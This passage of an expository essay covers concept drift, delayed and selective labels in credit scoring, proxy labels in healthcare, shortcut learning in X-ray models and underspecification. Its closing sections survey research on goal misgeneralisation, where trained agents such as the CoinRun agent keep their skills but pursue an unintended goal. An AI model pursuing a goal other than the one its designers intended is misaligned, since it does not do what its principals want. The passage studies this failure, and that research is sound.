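where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of concepts. To halve the permitted error, the concept has to drift more than four times as slowly. And no learner can follow a concept that switches at random, after every case, between covering everybody and covering nobody.

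### Labels that arrive a year late

FLORA and the alarm, like STAGGER, need the right answer soon after each prediction. The electricity market provided it almost at once, since prices changed every five minutes, but lenders have to wait. Hofer, Krempl and colleagues (2023), in *Models for Drift Adaptive Scoring*, call this delay verification latency. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, note that a loan is commonly labeled a default if it becomes ninety days overdue within twelve months of being issued, so even the newest labels describe loans made a year earlier.

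Suppose people who borrow from January 2026 onwards are more likely to default than earlier borrowers with the same attributes. The first complete labels for them arrive in January 2027. If about a hundred arrive each month, the alarm in the worked example would take roughly another month to go off, and by then the lender will have used the old model for about thirteen months since the change. If the lender then retrains the model on the last three years of labelled loans, nearly all of those loans will predate the change.

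After six months, some borrowers have defaulted, but none has yet gone twelve months without defaulting, so every completed label is a default. The lender therefore can't just use the labels it has. It can watch early missed payments instead, though these are only a proxy for default within twelve months.

It can also monitor the scores that the model gives to new applicants, which requires no labels. A common measure of how much the scores have shifted is the population stability index, which adds up (*b* − *a*) ln(*b*/*a*) over bands of scores, where *a* is the share of applicants in a band during the reference period and *b* is the share now. The index is zero if the shares are unchanged. If half the applicants used to score above a cut-off and now only a fifth do, the index for the two bands above and below the cut-off is 0.42.

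*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) applied this measure to loans from LendingClub, a US company that arranged loans between individuals. The index rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 0.759 in 2018. The scores changed a lot, but the index doesn't measure whether people with a given score became more likely to default. For example, a recession could raise defaults without affecting the index if the mix of applicants stayed the same.

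### How much do credit models drift?

Recent studies have mostly tested models on old loans in date order, since lenders rarely publish results from models in use. They usually report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid (0.5 for random guessing).

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 from 2016. The share of defaults had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 per cent. The models still ranked borrowers as well as before, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66, and models trained on 2016 loans did only slightly better. But the default probabilities predicted by the 2013 models were now wrong by seven to eight percentage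 points on average.

A model's probabilities can become wrong while its ranking of borrowers stays the same, if everyone's risk moves together. Suppose defaulters and repayers each look the same as before, but a larger share of borrowers default. Bayes' rule then multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same number, here about 1.64. A borrower with a 10 per cent risk now has a 15 per cent risk, and one with a 30 per cent risk now has 41 per cent. Their order is unchanged, but a lender that set its interest rates by the old figures would charge both borrowers too little. When the researchers corrected everyone's odds by a single factor, most of the error disappeared. They calculated that factor from the actual default rate for 2016, which a lender would not have known at the time.

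Borrowers may not have become riskier. The dataset includes only loans that had been settled by some unrecorded date. A loan can default early but usually takes its full term to repay, so defaults may be overrepresented among the 2016 loans because many good loans were still being repaid and were therefore left out.

Shoeibi and colleagues also checked how sensitive their tests were by changing labels according to a rule. The tests responded clearly only when the rule had changed 9.2 per cent of the labels, and only for one kind of model, so they could have missed smaller changes in the relation between attributes and default.

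Rahman and Tabassum looked at a longer period, using about 1.35 million LendingClub loans made between 2007 and 2018. They compared four ways of maintaining a model from 2010 onwards:

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 |
| Correct the probabilities every year | 0.608 | 2.6 |
| Retrain every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 2.5 |
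| Update only when tests detect drift | 0.641 | 3.2 |

Over nine years, the last policy retrained the model once and corrected its probabilities twice, yet achieved more than half of the ranking improvement that came from yearly retraining. However, Rahman and Tabassum chose the policy's thresholds using the same nine years they tested it on. The model that was never updated also had only the company's first two and a half years to learn from, so part of its disadvantage may come from too little data rather than from drift. Yearly retraining also used the outcomes of the previous year's loans, many of which a real lender would not yet have known.

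All three models tested in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) also had somewhat lower AUCs on later borrowers, although their ranking stayed the same. Amed and colleagues found that logistic regression and neural networks deteriorated more than ensembles of decision trees, which still needed frequent updates. These results support checking credit models regularly, but they don't establish how quickly such models generally go out of date.

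### Language models and amended laws

If a legislature changes a legal definition after a language model's training cutoff, the model has learned a concept that courts no longer apply to new events. This is a redefinition, like the sixty-day rule, but its published date makes it convenient to test. According to *CALRK-Bench* (2026), the 2025 study LawShift found that language models often failed to adjust their judgments when the law changed.

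In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) compiled 312 questions about German statutes whose answers depend on the date, and tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined two mistakes: applying a superseded rule because the amendment came after the model's training cutoff, and applying the newest rule the model knows to events that an older one governs. They tested the models alone, with web search, and with two systems that worked out the date of the events and retrieved only the version of the law in force then. They concluded that a reliable system has to treat that date as a strict condition on which rules it may use.

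The preference for newer law can be strong. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) gave models the facts of a case and asked which version of a statute applied. They scored over 70 per cent when the newer version applied and below 25 per cent when the older one did. The models did well on separate questions about the law itself, and simple hints about how laws apply over time substantially improved their choices. Many of the errors therefore seem to occur because the models fail to use knowledge they already have, a problem that more recent training text alone would not fix.

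FLORA handles most changes by forgetting, but that would be a mistake here because courts usually judge an act by the law in force when it took place. Suppose a country used to define rape by the use of force and now defines it by the absence of consent. The same description of an encounter may fit the new definition but not the old one, so a model that classifies cases from both periods needs both definitions. The correct rule then includes a date, as Goodman's "grue" does, and a preference for rules without dates would lead the model to the wrong answer.

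## What does a credit model learn when it learns default risk?

A lender that wants to avoid bad loans may mean several things by a bad loan. It may want to avoid people who are unable to repay, people who could repay but are unwilling to, or people on whom it will lose money. These groups overlap, but a label for one can be a poor label for another, as four borrowers show:

| Borrower | Ninety days late in the first year? | Able to afford the loan? | Profitable for the lender? |
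|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on time by falling behind with the rent | No | No | Yes |
| Withholds payment in a quarrel over a fee, then pays with late charges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repays everything in the first week | No | Yes | No |
| Borrows more than their wages can cover and stops paying | Yes | No | No |

A model trained on the first column would treat the first and third borrowers alike, though one cannot afford the loan and the other costs the lender money.

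Whether a loan is profitable also depends on its price and on how much the lender recovers after a default. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, calculate profits for small loans averaging $375 at 17.33 per cent interest, so a borrower who repays in full pays $440. If the lender recovers nothing from defaulters, it breaks even when 14.8 per cent of borrowers default. If it recovers half of what they owe, it breaks even at 29.5 per cent. Lending to applicants with a 20 per cent risk of default therefore loses money on average in the first case and makes money in the second.

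### Ninety days late

When EU banks work out how much capital to hold against losses, they must use the definition of default in *Article 178 Default of an obligor* of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. A borrower is in default if they are more than 90 days late on a material debt, or if the bank considers them unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes a step such as selling the collateral.

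The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2017) set out how to count the days a payment is overdue. The count starts when any principal, interest or fee is unpaid on its due date. It stops if a law suspends repayment, and the bank may stop it if a dispute about the debt has gone to court. It continues if the borrower just refuses to pay while arguing with the bank. Once the count passes 90 days, the borrower is in default, and no employee may decide otherwise except in a few listed cases, such as an error in the bank's own systems.

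*Response to consultation on Guidelines*, an industry submission, objected that the draft rules were too strict. It argued that large companies often pay late because of faults in their own data and payment systems, so a model of their defaults would largely predict those faults, and company size would be the best predictor. The final rules make exceptions for the bank's errors and failed transfers, but not for an invoice that the customer's accounts department has lost.

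The second condition depends more on judgement, so two clerks with the same records may disagree about whether someone is unlikely to pay. The guidelines list possible signs, such as the loss of a regular income or justified concerns about future income, and require each bank to specify others.

The bank's own actions can also produce a default. Suppose a struggling borrower owes payments that are worth €10,000 today, and the bank agrees to an easier schedule worth €9,850, which is 1.5 per cent less. The guidelines set the limit for such a reduction at no more than 1 per cent, so the borrower is in default even if she has never missed a payment. If the new schedule were worth €9,950, the bank would have to look for other signs of trouble before classifying her as in default. The EBA amended the guidelines in 2026 but kept the 1 per cent limit, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes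 official translation of amended guidelines* (2026).

### The event and the window

A label for credit scoring also needs an outcome window, the period in which a default must occur to count. Suppose that out of 1,000 loans, 40 first become ninety days late in the first year and another 35 in the second. The default rate is 4 per cent with a one-year window and 7.5 per cent with a two-year window. The shorter window provides labels sooner, but the 35 loans that default in the second year are labelled as good.

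If *X* is again the applicant's attributes, *Y* = 1 means that the recorded event happened within the window, and *A* = 1 means that the lender accepted the application, the model estimates

*P*(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *A* = 1).

This is the share of borrowers with attributes *x*, accepted under the lender's past policy and on its past terms, who had the recorded event within the window. It can differ greatly from the probability the lender needs to decide about new applicants, *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), which is the risk for everyone with those attributes who applies, on the terms the lender is about to offer.

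### Applicants without labels

Suppose a bank receives 400 applications from people with thin credit files, meaning they have borrowed too little for a credit bureau to know much about them. It accepts the 100 who have a guarantor and rejects the rest. Five of the 100 default, so the bank's records show a default rate of 5 per cent. If 20 per cent of the 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted, that is another 60 people, and the rate for the whole group is 65 out of 400, or 16.25 per cent.

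If the form has no question about guarantors, the model learns that people with thin files have a 5 per cent risk. A bank that relied on this and accepted everyone would have more than three times as many defaults as it expected. If the form records guarantors, the model still has no labelled example of someone with a thin file and no guarantor, so its prediction for such a person comes from its inductive bias, as it did for the unseen applicants in Mitchell's argument.

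Selective labels are labels that exist only because of an earlier decision. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term in 2017, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises because doctors often confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to send for a definitive test.

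The share of missing labels can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made to LendingClub in 2012, after leaving out loans without a final outcome. The company made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16.2 per cent) defaulted, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. Without further assumptions, the labels show only that the default rate for all applicants would have been between 2.2 per cent, if none of the rejected applicants had defaulted, and 88.6 per cent, if all of them had.

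Data from Kozodoi and colleagues show the size of the gap for one lender. Monedo, an online company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have rejected. It counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row. Among the 39,579 customers it had accepted in the usual way, 39 per cent of loans were bad, compared with 66 per cent in the random sample.

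Missing labels also make tests of a finished model unreliable, because the lender can only test it on people an earlier model accepted. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test suggested that 1.4 per cent of the loans the new model approved would go bad, but 21 per cent did when the model chose from a representative sample of applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented a model's fairness as well as its accuracy.

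A rejected applicant may not have a label at all. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that come into existence only when the lender accepts the applicant. The second description seems closer to the truth in lending, because "would have defaulted" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the loan. A person might repay a small loan and default on a large one.

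### Guessing the missing outcomes

Credit analysts try to correct for selective labels by reject inference, which uses information about rejected applicants to estimate how they would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues compared several methods on Monedo's data and tested the resulting models on the random sample:

| Method | What has to be true for it to work | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | Acceptance depended only on recorded attributes, and the model extends correctly to people unlike those accepted | 0.798 |
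| Label them all as defaulters | None of them would have repaid | 0.668 |
| Label them by the current model's predictions and a cut-off | The current model is right about people it has never seen | 0.803 |
| Parcelling: give each band of scores an assumed default rate | The lender knows how much riskier rejected people are than accepted people with similar scores | 0.804 |
| Reweighting: count accepted people who resemble rejected ones more heavily | Acceptance depended only on recorded attributes, and some people of every kind were accepted | 0.804 |
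| Heckman model: estimate acceptance and default together | The unrecorded influences on both follow an assumed joint distribution | 0.803 |
| Bias-aware self-learning: label only some rejected people, where the model is confident | Confident guesses are mostly right for rejected people who are not too unlike accepted ones | 0.817 |

The last method, the researchers' own, did best, but it improved on ignoring rejected applicants by less than 0.02. They conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a model.

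They had more success in estimating how good a model is. Their procedure draws random labels for the rejected applicants using default probabilities from an earlier model, tests the new model on all applicants, accepted and rejected, and averages the results over many draws. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. The procedure relies on the earlier model's probabilities, but in simulations even badly distorted probabilities gave better estimates than leaving the rejected applicants out.

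Reweighting needs enough accepted applicants of each kind, as the thin files show. Suppose the bank had also accepted ten of the 300 applicants without a guarantor, chosen at random, and two of them had defaulted. Each of the ten stands for thirty people, so the two defaults count as 60, and the estimated default rate is the correct 16.25 per cent. With one default among the ten, however, the estimate would have been 8.75 per cent, and with three, 23.75 per cent. If the bank had accepted nobody without a guarantor, reweighting could not have corrected the estimate.

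Most of the methods also depend on why the lender rejected people. If it followed a formula that used only recorded attributes, accepted and rejected people with the same attributes should have the same risk. Statisticians call this case "missing at random", where the missing labels are whether the rejected people would have defaulted. But if a loan officer turned down people who seemed evasive in an interview, the rejected applicants may be riskier than accepted applicants with the same recorded attributes. The lender's records would look the same in both cases, because they don't show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

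One way around this is to find what statisticians call a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts default but had no effect of its own on acceptance. Suppose people with the characteristic default more often and are rarer among accepted applicants than among all applicants. Since the bank didn't use the characteristic, it must have been rejecting likely defaulters on other grounds, and the size of the gap indicates how strongly it did so.

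Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for a shadow variable among the 13 characteristics that a German bank had recorded for 9,780 applicants. Four passed the test for having no effect on acceptance, but they hardly predicted default. The best predictor, the credit bureau score, also strongly affected acceptance. In LendingClub's much larger 2014 dataset, the credit score affected acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

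Bücker proves that this follows from how lenders select applicants. If a lender accepts people according to the best score it can build from their recorded characteristics, any characteristic that improves the score also affects who gets a loan. A shadow variable would have to be a useful characteristic that the lender had failed to use. Bücker reanalysed a published study of the German bank. The study had relied on one of the four weak characteristics and estimated that, among applicants with identical records, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for those who would repay. In the reanalysis, the data were compatible with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

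Bücker then tested how much a mild departure from the usual assumption would matter. Nine of the characteristics in a model of the bank's existing customers had seemed statistically significant. If, among people with identical records, the bank was up to 1.65 times as likely to accept someone who would repay as someone who wouldn't, only one of the nine, the lowest credit bureau class, still had a clear direction of effect.

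A model trained on accepted applicants will give a score to anyone, so a lender can easily overlook the problem. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a model for loans to small Malaysian businesses. The researchers trained it on approved applicants and then applied it to 264 rejected ones. It rated 256 of them as high risk and none as low risk, which the paper takes as a sign that the rejections were not arbitrary. The result shows that the rejected businesses resembled the worse customers among the approved ones. But nobody had observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so it can't show that the rejections were right.

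Lending to some applicants at random, as Monedo did, avoids most of these assumptions, but it is expensive when two thirds of the loans go bad. Otherwise the gaps tend to persist, because each model determines which labels the next one is trained on. If a model wrongly rates people with thin files as too risky, the lender rejects them all and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies cases where the model also changes the applicant population. For instance, people who learn that the lender penalizes credit card debt may pay off their cards just before applying.

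### When the decision changes the outcome

A lender's past decisions also affect the labels of the people it did accept, because loan terms can influence whether a borrower defaults. A loan of €10,000 over three years costs about €323 a month at 10 per cent interest and €425 at 30 per cent. Someone who can spare €350 a month will repay the first loan and probably default on the second. If a lender has always charged irregular workers 30 per cent, irregular work will predict default partly because of that rate, and the lender may then use the prediction to justify the rate.

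An experiment in South Africa shows that loan terms affect default even when the borrowers are alike. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2009 that a lender promised randomly chosen borrowers cheaper future loans if they repaid on time. The borrowers learned of the promise only after agreeing to take a loan, so it could not have affected who applied. Those who received it defaulted less. Some of the other borrowers' defaults must therefore have reflected their incentives as well as their ability to repay, although the default labels would have been the same either way.

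The best-known example of this problem comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. As Rich Caruana and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other patients.

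Every patient in the data had a label, and the rule was accurate for patients who received the usual care. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed that accuracy. But the hospitals needed to know how likely a patient was to die if sent home, and the model would have recommended home treatment for people who had survived because of intensive care. The bank that lent to people with thin files only if they had a guarantor could make the same mistake. If it decided such people were safe and stopped asking for guarantors, it would remove one of the reasons they had repaid.

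The most accurate early model was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar rules the network might have learned. Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients to build a model that adds up a separate, readable contribution from each attribute and from some pairs of attributes. It again scored asthma as lowering the risk, along with heart disease and chest pain. A doctor can spot and correct such a score, but only by knowing something about the hospital's past decisions that isn't in the data.

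### Cost in place of need

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that US hospitals used to find patients who would benefit from a programme of extra care, such as more appointments and help from specialist nurses. The programme automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent, and doctors considered others with scores above the 55th percentile. It was meant for the people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care, which was recorded accurately but is not the same as need.

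The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records. The model did not use race. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the model had learned its label about equally well for both groups. But Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

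This was because Black patients with the same number of conditions cost about $1,800 less a year, largely because they had received less care. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

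They then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The software's maker found the same bias in national data on about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to combine predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

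The new label is also a proxy. A patient has a recorded condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who seldom see a doctor may still seem healthier than they are.

### Testing a label

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply a method from the social sciences to problems like this. A construct, in their terms, is something like health need or creditworthiness that we cannot observe directly and have to infer from things we can. A measurement has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct. They distinguish this from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Hospital bills are reliable, since two accountants will reach the same total, but they had poor validity as a measure of need.

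The EBA's rule against expert judgement favours reliability in the same way. A strict count of days gives the same label whoever does the counting, and it prevents a bank from sparing a favoured customer. But it also labels a solvent company a defaulter if a lost invoice delays payment for long enough. The industry submission proposed letting experts correct such cases, which could make the labels more valid but would let two banks label the same company differently.

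Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several questions, some of which a lender can ask about its own labels. Does the label cover everything the lender means? If the lender wants to avoid loans that people can't afford, a label based on ninety days of missed payments will miss the borrower who stopped paying rent to keep up with the loan. Does the label agree with other measures of the same thing, such as missed payments to other lenders or bankruptcy? Is it also affected by things unrelated to the construct, such as faults in a payment system? Obermeyer's study suggests asking these questions separately for each group, because cost could seem a reasonable measure of need until the researchers compared Black and White patients.

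The measurement can also become less reliable once people act on it. A bank that judges its staff by the number of ninety-day defaults gives them a reason to offer payment holidays to borrowers who are 85 days overdue, which lowers the count without making anyone better able to repay. The EBA's rule on restructured loans limits this, because a concession that reduces the debt by more than 1 per cent also counts as a default.

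Recent work on credit labels by Bücker, Kozodoi and colleagues and in *Hidden Tails* mostly takes the definition of default as given and studies the applicants whose outcomes are missing. A lender could also repeat Obermeyer's experiment on its own data by training one model on ninety-day defaults, another on the money lost on each loan, and a third on signs of hardship such as missed rent, then checking which applicants one model accepts and another rejects.

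The AUC wouldn't show which model to use, because each would be tested against its own label. A model of ninety-day defaults could score higher than a model of hardship just because missed payments are easier to predict. To choose between them, the lender would have to look at the applicants the models disagree about and decide which ones it had meant to turn away.

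## Why can a model match its labels and still learn a different concept?

Suppose a lender has defined default and labels its loans exactly by that definition. It trains a model on 1,000 past loans, in which every borrower with irregular work defaulted and every borrower with steady work repaid. All the irregular workers also happened to apply on paper, while all the steady workers applied online. The rules "irregular work" and "applied on paper" then give the same answer for every borrower, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them.

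A model can match its labels and still learn a different concept when more than one concept fits the training data. Suppose that during one period, every borrower with irregular work applied on paper and defaulted, and no other borrower did either. A model trained on these loans could predict default from irregular work or from paper applications, and its inductive bias determines which one it learns. Detecting irregular work may require combining months of bank transactions, whereas a single box on the form records how someone applied, so a network trained by gradient descent could easily learn the box. It would then be right about every other loan from the same period, but if the lender stopped accepting paper forms, it would predict that nobody defaults.

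The box is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended concept. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general mechanism in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data and still give different answers on later cases. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive bias and on chance, such as its random starting weights. Unlike with "green" and "grue", adding one example, an irregular worker who applied online, could separate the lender's two rules.

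### Signs of the hospital

Some X-ray models have used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for detecting pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new images from both places and from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2 per cent) than in those from the NIH (1.2 per cent) or Indiana (1.0 per cent).

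A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked images only by which hospital they came from had an AUC of 0.861 on the first test, because Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the two hospitals' images with pneumonia and only 20 per cent of those without it.

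The networks could easily have learned to recognise the hospital. A separate network trained to do so correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify its source.

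When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each training hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was about as good, so the fall from 0.931 reflects a misleadingly high score on the mixed test rather than worse performance in Indiana.

To see whether the shortcut also did harm, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent and changed only how the cases were divided:

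| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the mixed test and the worse they tended to do in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The labels were also not quite uniform, since a patient at Mount Sinai was labelled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. But every test used images that were not in the training set, so memorisation can't explain the high scores.

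Balancing the diagnosis across hospitals, as in the middle row, is also a remedy because it makes the hospital useless as a predictor. A designer can do this only after realising that the hospital matters, and it can leave shortcuts within a hospital in place. At Mount Sinai, another network could tell emergency department images from ward images every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers had to look through the images by hand before they noticed that the emergency department stored its X-rays with the colours inverted.

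Early models for detecting COVID-19 may have learned to tell adults from children instead. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published studies took their images of people without the disease from a collection of children aged one to five, so a model could have done well on such data without learning to recognize the disease.

Testing at another hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a tube. A model that detects tubes might do well at hospitals everywhere but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who have not been treated yet.

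Another remedy is to train a model to reduce its error on whichever group it does worst on, instead of its average error. Suppose twenty of the lender's 1,000 borrowers had broken the pattern. Ten irregular workers applied online and defaulted, and ten steady workers applied on paper and repaid. The rule "applied on paper" would then be wrong about only 2 per cent of borrowers overall, but about everyone in those two groups. In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained networks this way and found that large ones also needed strong limits on how closely they fitted the training data. Without those limits, a network can memorise the twenty exceptions, which leaves no training error in any group to correct.

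To use this method, the lender has to suspect the form, record which form each borrower used, and have some borrowers who break the pattern. The original 1,000 loans included no such borrowers, so the method could not have helped.

### Equal scores, different rules

At the two training hospitals, using the shortcut improved the score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied cases where several rules score equally well and training returns one more or less arbitrarily. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

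One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects *β* others a day at first and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

*β* − 1/*D*.

The rate is 0.2 both when *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10 and when *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2, so early case counts can't distinguish the two epidemics. But the standard equations predict that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak of the first and under 5 per cent at the peak of the second. A program that fits the early counts could return either pair of values, depending on where it starts its search. An independent study of how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish them, but more accurate early counts would not.

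D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not reliably have given the most robust one.

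Two of ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease in diabetics gave about equally accurate probabilities for images from the four types of camera used in training, but differed markedly on a fifth type.

The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent. The researchers then tested the models on sentences that mentioned an occupation, where grammar determined the answer and gender was irrelevant. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. This correlation had almost no relation to accuracy, so the models did not need to rely heavily on stereotypes to do well.

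The fifth camera and the occupation sentences are stress tests, which check a model on cases chosen to expose a particular weakness. Designing one requires knowing what might change after training and what the right answers would then be. Training several copies of a model and comparing their answers requires less foresight, because the copies disagree where the training data didn't determine the answer. Pairs of copies of the image classifier disagreed on about a quarter of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and on about half when the same kinds of object appeared in unusual settings. However, if every copy of the lender's model learned "applied on paper", comparing them would not reveal the error, because they would all give the same wrong answers.

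### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives rewards, which serve as its labels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and is rewarded only for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

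In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, so the agent was probably picking up most of its coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. The original levels had already varied widely in layout and obstacles, so the agent learned to get through unfamiliar levels. But the coin was always at the end, so that variety did not help the agent distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end".

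More variation doesn't always work so quickly. In a second game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers instead placed the cheese anywhere within a small region around that corner, the mouse still used location as a guide. It stopped only when the region was quite large.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the agent has made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of trials. The reward was correct throughout training, but it didn't distinguish between colour and shape as the goal. Bruner's subjects could have found out which one mattered by picking another card.

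Even when the examples contain information that separates two rules, that information may have little effect on which rule the model learns. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in a game where it could pick up shields for protection. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, so it collected fewer apples. It had never received a reward for a shield during training, but always favouring shields would have worked well in the 25-step games. Training on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

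In all these cases, the designers needed to know which features to vary. Armstrong and colleagues tried to reduce that requirement by generating rival rules for a person to choose between. From unlabelled images of 50 levels with the coin in random places, their program produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. It could then show a person a typical image of success for each. Once the coin had been chosen, further training raised the agent's success rate to 71.7 per cent. An agent that pursued both goals, with no human choice between them, reached 65.4 per cent.

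A question like this would have decided between the last two rules in Mitchell's version space. The designers don't have to guess beforehand that the coin's position matters, but they need images from the new conditions, and the intended goal has to be among the candidates. The method belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, and the paper tested it on only one game.

### Is this only ordinary error?

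A sceptic could object that we can describe these experiments without referring to concepts. The models made more mistakes in conditions unlike those of their training, as we should expect. PAC learning guarantees nothing in such conditions, and Shah and colleagues themselves classify goal misgeneralisation as one kind of failure to generalise.

Knowing that conditions have changed isn't enough to predict which mistakes a model will make. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It had trained alongside an expert who always did so. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner who took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner, though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. An agent that had learned to follow its partner would take that path,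 and would also have visited the spheres in the right order during training.

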